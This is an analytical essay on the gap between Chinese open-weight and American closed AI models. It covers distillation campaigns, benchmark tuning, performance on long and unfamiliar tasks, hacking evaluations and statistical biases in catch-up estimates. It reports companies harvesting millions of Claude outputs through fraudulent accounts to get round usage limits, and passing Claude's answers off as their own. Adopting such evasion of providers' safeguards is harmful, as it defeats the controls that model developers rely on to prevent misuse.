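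Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and Lambert argues that a follower has to pay for it itself. But the leader's outputs can make the practice more productive. A model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries will get at least one success in 16 tries less than 2% of the time, so it has little to learn from. If training on the leader's solutions first raises its chance to one in 20, it will get at least one success in 16 tries 56% of the time. CNAS describes such a cycle, in which a model that has imitated good solutions can then practise on harder problems.

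### Being close and staying close

A skill that a follower distils from a leader's outputs can be real, unlike points gained by memorising a test, which disappear on other tasks. If a follower's model can repair software as well as the leader's, it has caught up on that skill, even if it learned by training on the leader's repairs. Distillation isn't a measurement error for someone who wants to know how close the follower is today.

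Someone who wants to know how long a leader could hold an advantage by keeping its model private needs a different number. Let L again be the true interval, and d the months that the leader's outputs saved the follower. Without those outputs, the interval would have been

L₀ = L + d.

If a follower caught up in six months and saved four by distilling the leader's outputs, it would have needed ten months without distillation. The published intervals estimate how long followers took to catch up and give no information about how much time distillation saved.

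Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, argue that distillation makes Chinese models look more independently developed than they are. They compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The comparison only partly fits, because a distilled model works, whereas the extra Soviet missiles did not exist. Policymakers could instead overestimate how fast the follower would move with no leader to learn from.

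This matters for Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If the leader slowed down, a follower that depends heavily on the leader's outputs would slow somewhat too, because it would have fewer new things to copy. The leader could then slow down by more than L suggests. But a follower that distils can still overtake the leader. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

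### What students gain in controlled studies

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these models to be about as good as ChatGPT, but on more targeted tests they closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the answers did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its substance. This result became the standard argument against distillation, but the paper's largest imitation model had only 13 billion parameters, and current followers collect long chains of reasoning as well as chat answers.

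Training on reasoning can produce much larger gains. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its score rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. Training only on questions and answers raised it to 3.4%. On the harder MATH problems, questions and answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11%, and the leaders' reasoning added only one to five points. The starting scores are suspiciously low for a model of this size, so part of the jump on GSM8K probably came from learning the answer format the test expects.

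Distillation can also make a student model worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared students of two Qwen2.5 teachers, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. Most students improved after distillation, but on some tasks at least one got worse, and on those tasks the teacher's strength did not reliably predict the result.

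*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. Every student became more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt. But in all 27 groups of results, the single-attempt score after distillation stayed below the share of problems that the student could solve at least once in many attempts before distillation. The set of problems it could solve at all barely changed. In two cases that set lost more problems than it gained, with 11 lost and 3 gained in one, and 22 lost and 9 gained in the other.

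If the same is true of large models, distillation mainly makes a follower reliable at things it could already do occasionally. This would raise its score considerably on a benchmark that allows one attempt per question, and could move it past several thresholds at once. It would help much less with problems the follower could never solve before distillation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that the gains spread further. It reports that, in Anthropic's own research, distilling a leading model helped a student acquire dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little on those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that the student picks up general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task. The company gives no scores or set-up for these experiments, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Still, the student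 models in the academic studies were small, while the companies that Anthropic accuses train some of the largest open-weight models, which may well absorb more from a teacher.

### How much followers have collected

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It said that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its response, through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought help with programming and tool use, while DeepSeek asked for step-by-step reasoning and used Claude to grade answers.

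In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five. Each daily average in the table is a company's count divided by the number of days it covers, which for Alibaba and Moonshot is assumed to be three full months.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
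| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is higher than DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. DeepSeek's figure covers only a fortnight, which may have been unusually busy. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers in an earlier letter that Alibaba's use came to 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

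OpenAI has published much smaller numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said on 30 September that it had found a network of over 15,000 users and linked the network's core to people at Moonshot. Activity rose sharply to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July. Google described a single campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to collect its model's reasoning.

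The number of exchanges can differ from the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Anthropic, also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work and kept at least some of them for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. A tester who uses a follower's own service might therefore be scoring the leader's model. Anthropic describes requests from customers, not benchmark runs, and researchers can avoid the problem by running the downloaded weights themselves.

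The accused companies have said little. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry is right that the technique is common. For example, Lambert's own institute relied on synthetic data for its open model Olmo 3.

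### How many months does it save?

Lambert estimates that the exchanges in Anthropic's February account contained 150 to 400 billion tokens in all, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 came to 20 billion tokens. He thinks the exchanges could meaningfully improve a model, but he doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities, or that anyone could easily measure its effect as months of lag. Using another model's outputs well is a research problem, and the companies also have excellent reinforcement learning systems. He accepts that distillation can bring massive gains in a skill the follower has no training process for.

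CNAS draws the stronger conclusion from Lambert's estimate that, even divided among three companies, the tokens would exceed the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that R1's fine-tuning data was 6.4 billion tokens. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, only 8 to 21 times as much, and the real split was far from equal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain less than 4 billion tokens, fewer than R1's fine-tuning data, while MiniMax's 13 million contain 130 to 325 billion. So in February, the volume argument was strong for MiniMax and weak for DeepSeek. Lambert expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect on its V4 model. The 12.1 million exchanges from July don't change this for V4 Pro, which came out in April, but they could matter for later models.

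CNAS also argues that the practice must be worthwhile, because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not otherwise invest in it. That shows only that the benefit exceeds the cost, which may be tiny. Wildeford and Bearman, who want the US government to impose sanctions over distillation, call the expected cost to the companies trivial. A cheap shortcut is worth taking even if it saves only a week or two. CNAS makes two stronger points. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies must end their reliance on shortcuts. China also has few companies that sell expert-written training data and practice environments, which American developers buy in large quantities, so Chinese developers may be getting them from American models.

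CNAS concedes that nobody outside the companies can directly measure the effect of distillation. Outside researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, but they have neither the model nor the data, and such training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing the models' strengths doesn't help much. Distillation could explain why Chinese models come closer to American ones on software and science than on ARC-AGI, because those skills may be easier to copy. But the same pattern could come from companies focusing on skills that customers pay for, or from tuning for public tests.

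US government accusations of distillation haven't settled how much it contributed to the catching up. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill, H.R. 8283, to identify and punish the companies responsible. In September several US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in a joint advisory, though EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify its role in China's AI sector. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that a US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese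 developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### The defences of autumn 2026 as a test

Events in the autumn of 2026 came close to providing the missing experiment. On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that they were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. If followers depend on Claude's outputs, their lag should grow over the following months, while an unchanged lag would make Lambert's view more plausible.

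The experiment broke down almost immediately because followers could distil from other models instead. In late October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* named DeepSeek and Moonshot as companies that had turned to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship. The reports rely on anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK noted that neither company had confirmed them. Later, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* described a rush towards Google's models, again citing unnamed people. If these accounts are right, Anthropic's defences reduced distillation from Claude by much more than they reduced distillation overall. The followers also kept whatever they had already collected. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has learned from an American model, others can freely distil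 from that developer's model.

One of the models in the reports about Astra is DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017. If 1017 stands for 17 October, DeepSeek released it about six weeks after OpenAI began to roll out Astra. A follower can evidently use a new teacher quickly, at least for an update to a smaller model. Earlier in the year, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it.

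The United States was tightening its chip restrictions at the same time. The Department of Commerce made it harder for data centres in other Asian countries to rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Washington announced further limits on advanced chips in mid-November. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, but it attributes this to chips and distillation defences together, and either could lengthen the lag by itself.

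Researchers can't simply subtract the effect of chip restrictions from that of distillation, because the two may interact. Lambert sees paid access to a leader's model as a substitute for chips, since the leader's computers generate the training data. A follower with fewer chips would then need distillation more. Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. On that view, the restrictions also weaken distillation.

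ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, might help to separate the effect of chip restrictions from that of the new defences against distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is not among the seven companies that Anthropic accuses. If it kept to the ban, the chip restrictions affect it but the new defences hardly do. If its models fell behind as fast as those of the accused companies, chips would be the more likely cause, and if they did not, the defences would be. The comparison rests on one company and one reported policy, so it could only be suggestive.

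Researchers could also compare progress across subjects. A chip shortage should slow a follower in everything, while losing access to Claude should hurt most in programming and tool use, where followers collected the most Claude outputs. But this works only if distilled skills don't spread far beyond the subjects in the training data, and Anthropic says they do. Either comparison would also need time, because a model released in October may have trained on data its developer collected in the summer.

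### Has the dependence grown?

Distillation, like tuning, changes the trend only if its effect, d, has grown. If it has, followers have gained less ground on their own than it appears from the published figures.

Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that distillation is growing. The five counts that Anthropic published in September total about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times its February total. DeepSeek went from 150,000 exchanges to more than 12 million in two weeks. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one academic experiment, in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Companies have since developed software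 to automate this kind of work.

Some of the increase must come from better detection, and Anthropic's counts cover different periods and mix training data with other uses. Distillation was also common well before 2026. Lambert recalls that academics and builders of open models worried in 2022 and 2023 about whether terms of service allowed them to train on the outputs of paid models. Since then, leaders have hidden more of their models' reasoning. Reinforcement learning has also become more important, and a follower must largely do that for itself.

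The large campaigns of 2026 also came too late to explain the best-known fall in the interval, from Meta's 16 months to DeepSeek's 4.3, which was complete by January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using its models' reasoning to build R1, so some dependence is possible there too. But distillation could explain the whole twelve-month fall only if the leader's outputs saved DeepSeek a year more than they saved Meta. DeepSeek on its own would then not have matched o1-preview until January 2026. That is hard to believe, because DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a sister model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first training on example solutions. With the more cautious endpoints, an extra saving of three and a half months would be enough to explain the fall. No party to the dispute has published an estimate in months that could confirm or rule out a saving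 of that size.

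## Does matching one skill mean matching general ability?

A follower that tunes for a test or trains on a leader's solutions can match the leader at the skills it targets and remain well behind elsewhere. Matching the leader more broadly takes general robustness, which means performing well on tasks unlike those developers usually train and test on, completing long tasks where one early mistake can spoil the rest, and solving the same problem reliably over repeated attempts. If a follower matches the leader's narrow skills first and its robustness months later, the catch-up interval will be months shorter when measured by those skills than when measured by robustness.

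### What an average over tests hides

On 16 June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with several closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The table gives the models' scores in per cent.

| CAISI's test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview's lead over GLM-5.2 |
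|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school maths contest) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.0 | −2.8 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school maths contest) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (school maths contest) | 95.5 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 2.2 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
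| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 65.6 | 26.3 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |

The plain average of the nine gaps is 14 points, but only one test, SWE-bench Verified, has a gap close to that. Leaving out the three maths contests would raise the average to 21 points, and adding more easy contests would lower it below 14, even though neither model would have changed.

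A test that nearly every model passes can't separate them. In item response theory, two models that are two units of ability apart would score 27% and 73% on a test whose difficulty is midway between their abilities, but 98.2% and 99.8% on a test four units easier than the weaker model's level. OTIS AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points, and a gap of 1.6 points can't be distinguished from chance. Every model CAISI listed scored at least 95% on all three contests.

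Item response theory reduces this problem because a question gives information about a model in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 98%, so easy questions hardly affect the estimate. CAISI fitted its ratings to 15 benchmarks and 35 models and found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the overall lag was about six months.

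The method still gives each model a single ability rating. On PortBench, Mythos Preview was about 1.7 units ahead of GLM-5.2, though this conversion is rough because PortBench counts the share of hidden checks a program passes. If its lead were that large at everything, Mythos Preview would have scored about 98% on GPQA Diamond, not 92.9%. Faulty questions may hold down the best scores on GPQA Diamond, as they do on SWE-bench Verified. If they don't explain the shortfall, Mythos Preview's lead was much larger in translating programs than in answering science questions, and a single rating can't represent both.

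Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the only held-out test in the table. Bad hosting is unlikely to explain the gap, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. CAISI also found that scores on the maths contests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The prompt mostly specifies the answer format, so the drop may partly reflect how the answers were marked.

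The same thing happens with whole indexes. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the analyst firm RedMonk found Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, to be on a par with Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular average of about ten tests. But it came tenth on the Vals Index, which leans towards practical work by agents.

### Unfamiliar tasks

In October 2025, students on a graduate AI course at EPFL in Switzerland each proposed five questions that were easy for people but that the best chatbots got wrong. The tasks included counting objects in a picture and writing text of an exact length. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the collection to 235 questions and tested 38 models on them. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.5 averaged 84.0% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.3%, while GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, averaged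 73.8%. Open-weight models also tended to do worse than closed models with similar scores on the Artificial Analysis index. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that developers may have optimised their models for widely used tests, which would make those tests a poor guide to less common tasks.

Despite the ten-point gap, these scores place GLM-5.2 three to six months behind OpenAI, no further than in CAISI's overall rating. It beat GPT-5.2, which scored 70.6%, but fell short of GPT-5.4, which scored 78.9% and came out about three months before GLM-5.2. The ranking also depends on whether the models can run Python code. When they could, GPT-5.4 dropped to 73.6%, just below GLM-5.2's 75.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose to 86.1%.

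The sample has only about 108 text questions, and most scores have a standard error of three to four points. The students wrote their questions mainly to defeat two leading chatbots, which were probably closed models. If so, the questions target the leaders' weaknesses and make followers look closer than they are.

The difference is larger on questions that include images, where the best open-weight model scored 49% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67%. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 models took only the text questions because they can't read images. The tests in the Artificial Analysis index that Santelmo and colleagues used were all text-only, so a follower that couldn't read images lost no points for it.

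Lags are also long on other unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models had not matched o1 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, eleven months after o1-preview appeared.

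### Long tasks

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a model must complete 32 equally hard steps to finish a task. A model that finishes in 10% of attempts succeeds at each step about 93% of the time, while one that finishes in 65% of attempts succeeds at each step about 98.7% of the time. On a test of single steps, the two models would score less than six percentage points apart.

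The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test of this length, a simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. So Kimi K3 got 60% as far as the leaders on average but finished about a sixth as often.

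On ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. Yet Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous commentary by scaling01 (2026). Moonshot itself said that Kimi K3 still trailed the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

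The lag can differ between short and long tasks even within hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks and on the simulated network. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier on the short tasks, at all four difficulty levels, but on the network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in hacking.

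AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard for it or because it can't sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress, which fits either explanation.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures long tasks more generally. It summarises each model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which the model should succeed half the time. Its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that R1 was roughly level with the leading models of September 2024 on general tasks, which agrees with the 4.3-month interval after o1-preview. On AI research tasks, R1 only matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had first released in May 2024, and did worse than every other leading model. R1's lag was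 therefore about four months on general tasks and up to eight on AI research tasks.

According to a comment under *How far behind are open models?*, the WeirdML team's May 2026 study, METR last measured a Chinese model in November 2025, when it tested a version of Kimi K2. The model's 50% time horizon was 58 minutes, about a third of that of the OpenAI model METR added the same day. If the leaders' horizon doubles every three to seven months, a threefold difference means a lag of five to eleven months. METR ran Kimi K2 through an outside hosting service, which may have lowered the result.

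Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes a similar weakness from ordinary use. He finds open-weight models less reliable when they have to keep track of a lot of text, and during long tasks he has to restart them more often than Claude or OpenAI's Codex. He thinks a single figure for the gap doesn't show which skills the followers have covered. He also offers an economic reason why followers match popular skills quickly. In his account, the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new training environments, the simulated tasks that models practice on, and followers buy the same environments later at a steep discount.

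Lambert also says that open-weight models do badly on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but unexpectedly well on many obscure benchmarks that nobody is likely to have trained for. He calls them "genuinely strong models" and thinks it is naive to attribute their success to tuning alone.

### Repeated attempts

Santelmo and colleagues gave every model each text question four times. GLM-5.2 was right in 73.8% of attempts and solved 84.3% of the questions at least once. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 84.0% and 89.8%. GPT-5.5 therefore led by about ten points per attempt, but by only 5.5 points when one correct answer in four attempts was enough. On the questions each model solved at least once, GLM-5.2 failed about one attempt in eight and GPT-5.5 about one in fifteen.

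A follower's users could try to make up the difference by running the model more often, since open-weight models are usually cheaper. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance of at least one success in n attempts at

r = 1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. The post concludes that in most of the pairs it compares, two runs of a Chinese model are enough to match the leading American model of the time on METR's tasks. Its author calls the calculation naive.

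The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that fails a problem once is more likely to fail it again. From GLM-5.2's single-attempt score of 73.8%, the formula predicts that four attempts would solve 99.5% of the blind-spots questions, but they solved only 84.3%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows the same pattern for GPT-5. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, one run would solve 50% of all the tasks and two runs would solve 58%, while the formula predicts 75%. No number of runs would solve more than 67%. Somebody also has to recognise which attempts worked, and on a long task that can take a lot of work.

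### The lag by subject

Estimates of the lag in hacking differ. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's combined hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking-only version of Epoch AI's index and put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

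| Ability | Follower | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | AISI |
| Simulated attack on a network | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months | AISI |
| Simulated attack on a network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | more than 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, combined score | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months | CAISI |
| Hacking, combined score | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
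| Hacking, combined score | open-weight models in general | 5.7 months | The Decoder |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | open-weight models in general | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Overall | best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |

CAISI's figures make followers look closer to the leaders in hacking than they are overall, while Epoch AI's make them look further behind in hacking. Part of the conflict comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for overall matches, which gives a lag of four months instead of six. Timing probably matters too, because in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. GLM-5.2 had matched the level just before those jumps, so its lag was short even though Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.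 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 around mid-August. If Barry counted back from then, GLM-5.3 was still at roughly the January or February level, and its lag had grown because the leaders had improved. AISI had warned in July that its four-month figure did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps.

### When one skill is enough

A government worried about cyberattacks may not care whether a follower's model can translate programs or count objects in pictures. A lead in hacking loses much of its strategic value once a follower's model hacks well enough to be dangerous, even if it is weak at everything else. RedMonk makes a similar argument about commercial use. It thinks a model's usefulness matters most, and that the closed models of November 2025 set the standard for being useful enough. It estimates that open-weight models met that standard between April and July 2026, five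 to eight months later.

Followers also have a reason to concentrate on a skill like hacking, and some results suggest this has worked. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. That was higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest closed models. On ExploitBench it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested, but Z.ai chose and ran these comparisons itself. Vals, which sells independent evaluations, ran two tests on mock company networks. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average. Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced hacking model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%.

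Reliability also matters less to an attacker than to most users. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack only once in ten attempts, but one success may be all an attacker needs. However, AISI's network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, each failed attempt could expose the attacker.

This reply is strongest for moderately difficult skills. Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 shows that a follower can match much of a skill and still lack its most dangerous part. Some advantages also depend on broad ability. A company that hopes to speed up its own AI research needs models that can carry out long, unfamiliar projects, the kind of work on which R1 was furthest behind.

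### Has the spread grown?

The gap between narrow and general lag doesn't seem to have widened much since early 2025, when METR's two lag estimates for R1 differed by up to four months. In mid-2026, AISI's lag estimates for short and long hacking tasks differed by almost three months for GLM-5.2 and more than two for V4 Pro.

Data from late 2026 weakly suggest that the spread between lags on different measures is growing. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on a broad index when its weights came out in November. That autumn, Epoch AI reported lags of six to seven months for hacking and furniture assembly, which is four to five months longer. But these figures describe different models and use different rules for matching, and the hacking figure covers one subject rather than measuring robustness. Cloutier and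 colleagues see the opposite change, arguing that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, unlike R1, can do many of the same real programming and agent tasks as closed models.

The best evidence would come from giving the same long tasks to every important new follower. METR's series comes closest, but METR added eight closed models and no Chinese ones between late November 2025 and May 2026.

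## Do the known cases leave out the results nobody copied?

Published comparisons count an interval only when a follower has matched a leader's result. GPT-4 and o1-preview appear in these comparisons because Meta and DeepSeek caught up with them. Results that no follower has matched are therefore missing from the average, though nobody decided to exclude them. This makes the average too short and can make it fall from year to year even when followers get no faster.

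### Pioneers that failed

Marketing researchers had the same problem when they studied whether the first firm to enter a market gains an advantage. Studies using two large databases had put the first entrant's market share at about 30%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, objected that both databases contained only firms that had survived. They searched old periodicals and books for the first seller in each of 36 product categories, from breakfast cereal to personal computers, and included it whether or not it had survived. Of the 36 pioneers, 17 had failed. With those counted as zero, the pioneers' average market share was 10%. The 19 survivors averaged 19%, so leaving out the failures almost doubles the apparent advantage of entering first.

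Definitions may explain some of the remaining difference. In one of the databases, a single informant at each firm classified the firm, and 52% of firms were classified as pioneers. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) disputes Golder and Tellis's classification of Xerox. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a follower because 3M sold copying machines nine years earlier, while Lieberman and Montgomery consider it the pioneer of plain-paper copying. The catch-up interval for an AI capability also depends on how the capability is defined. A follower may produce "a model that reasons at length" but never "a model as good as o1-preview on every reasoning test".

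Lieberman and Montgomery also cite a figure that accounts for innovations not yet copied. In 1981, Edwin Mansfield found that imitators had duplicated 60% of patented innovations within four years. An average catch-up interval of five months, by contrast, doesn't show whether followers matched 90% of results or 10%.

Averages of completed intervals leave out results that nobody has matched yet. Epoch AI's daily lag mostly avoids this problem because it has a value every day, whether or not anyone has matched the leader's newest results.

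### Recent results have had less time

Suppose matching a result takes 6, 12 or 24 months with equal chance, and always has. The intervals for old results average 14 months. For results that leaders showed 15 months ago, followers have matched only those that take 6 or 12 months, so the completed intervals average 9 months. For results only nine months old, the average is 6. A chart of these averages would show catch-up times falling from 14 months to 6, although the time needed to match a result has not changed.

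Statisticians call this right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates it with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. A person whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in that sample only if they died in less than 16 days, and a person whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died in less than five. People whose symptoms began later would therefore appear to have died faster, even if the disease had not changed.

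The false fall appears when researchers sort intervals by the date of the leader's result. If they sort by the date of the follower's match, as the WeirdML team did, the distortion moves to the start of the records. Suppose the records begin with results from January 2023, and followers take 6, 12 or 24 months to match them, in equal numbers. Matches in the second half of 2023 would all have taken 6 months, those in 2024 either 6 or 12, and those in 2025 6, 12 or 24. The average would rise from 6 months to 9 and then 14, which could hide a real shortening.

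### Keeping the unmatched results

The standard remedy is to keep unmatched results in the data as censored cases, whose intervals are known only to exceed a minimum. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the usual method in 1958. It estimates S(t), the chance that a result is still unmatched after t months:

S(t) = Π (1 − d_j / n_j), over all match times t_j up to t.

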